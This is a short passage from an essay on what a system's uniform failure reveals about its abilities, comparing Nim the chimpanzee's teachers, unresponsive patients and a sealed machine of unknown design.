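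When a system fails at everything, the observer can't make this comparison. She can try different outputs, simpler instructions and better rewards, as Nim's teachers did when they replaced speech with signs. Each sensible change that makes no difference is further evidence that the system lacks the ability. She can also ask how often similar systems with the ability pass the same test. For patients, she can estimate this roughly from those who visibly respond. For a sealed machine of unknown design there is no such group, so she has little idea what *s* is, and the machine's silence is weak evidence about its intelligence, however long it lasts.
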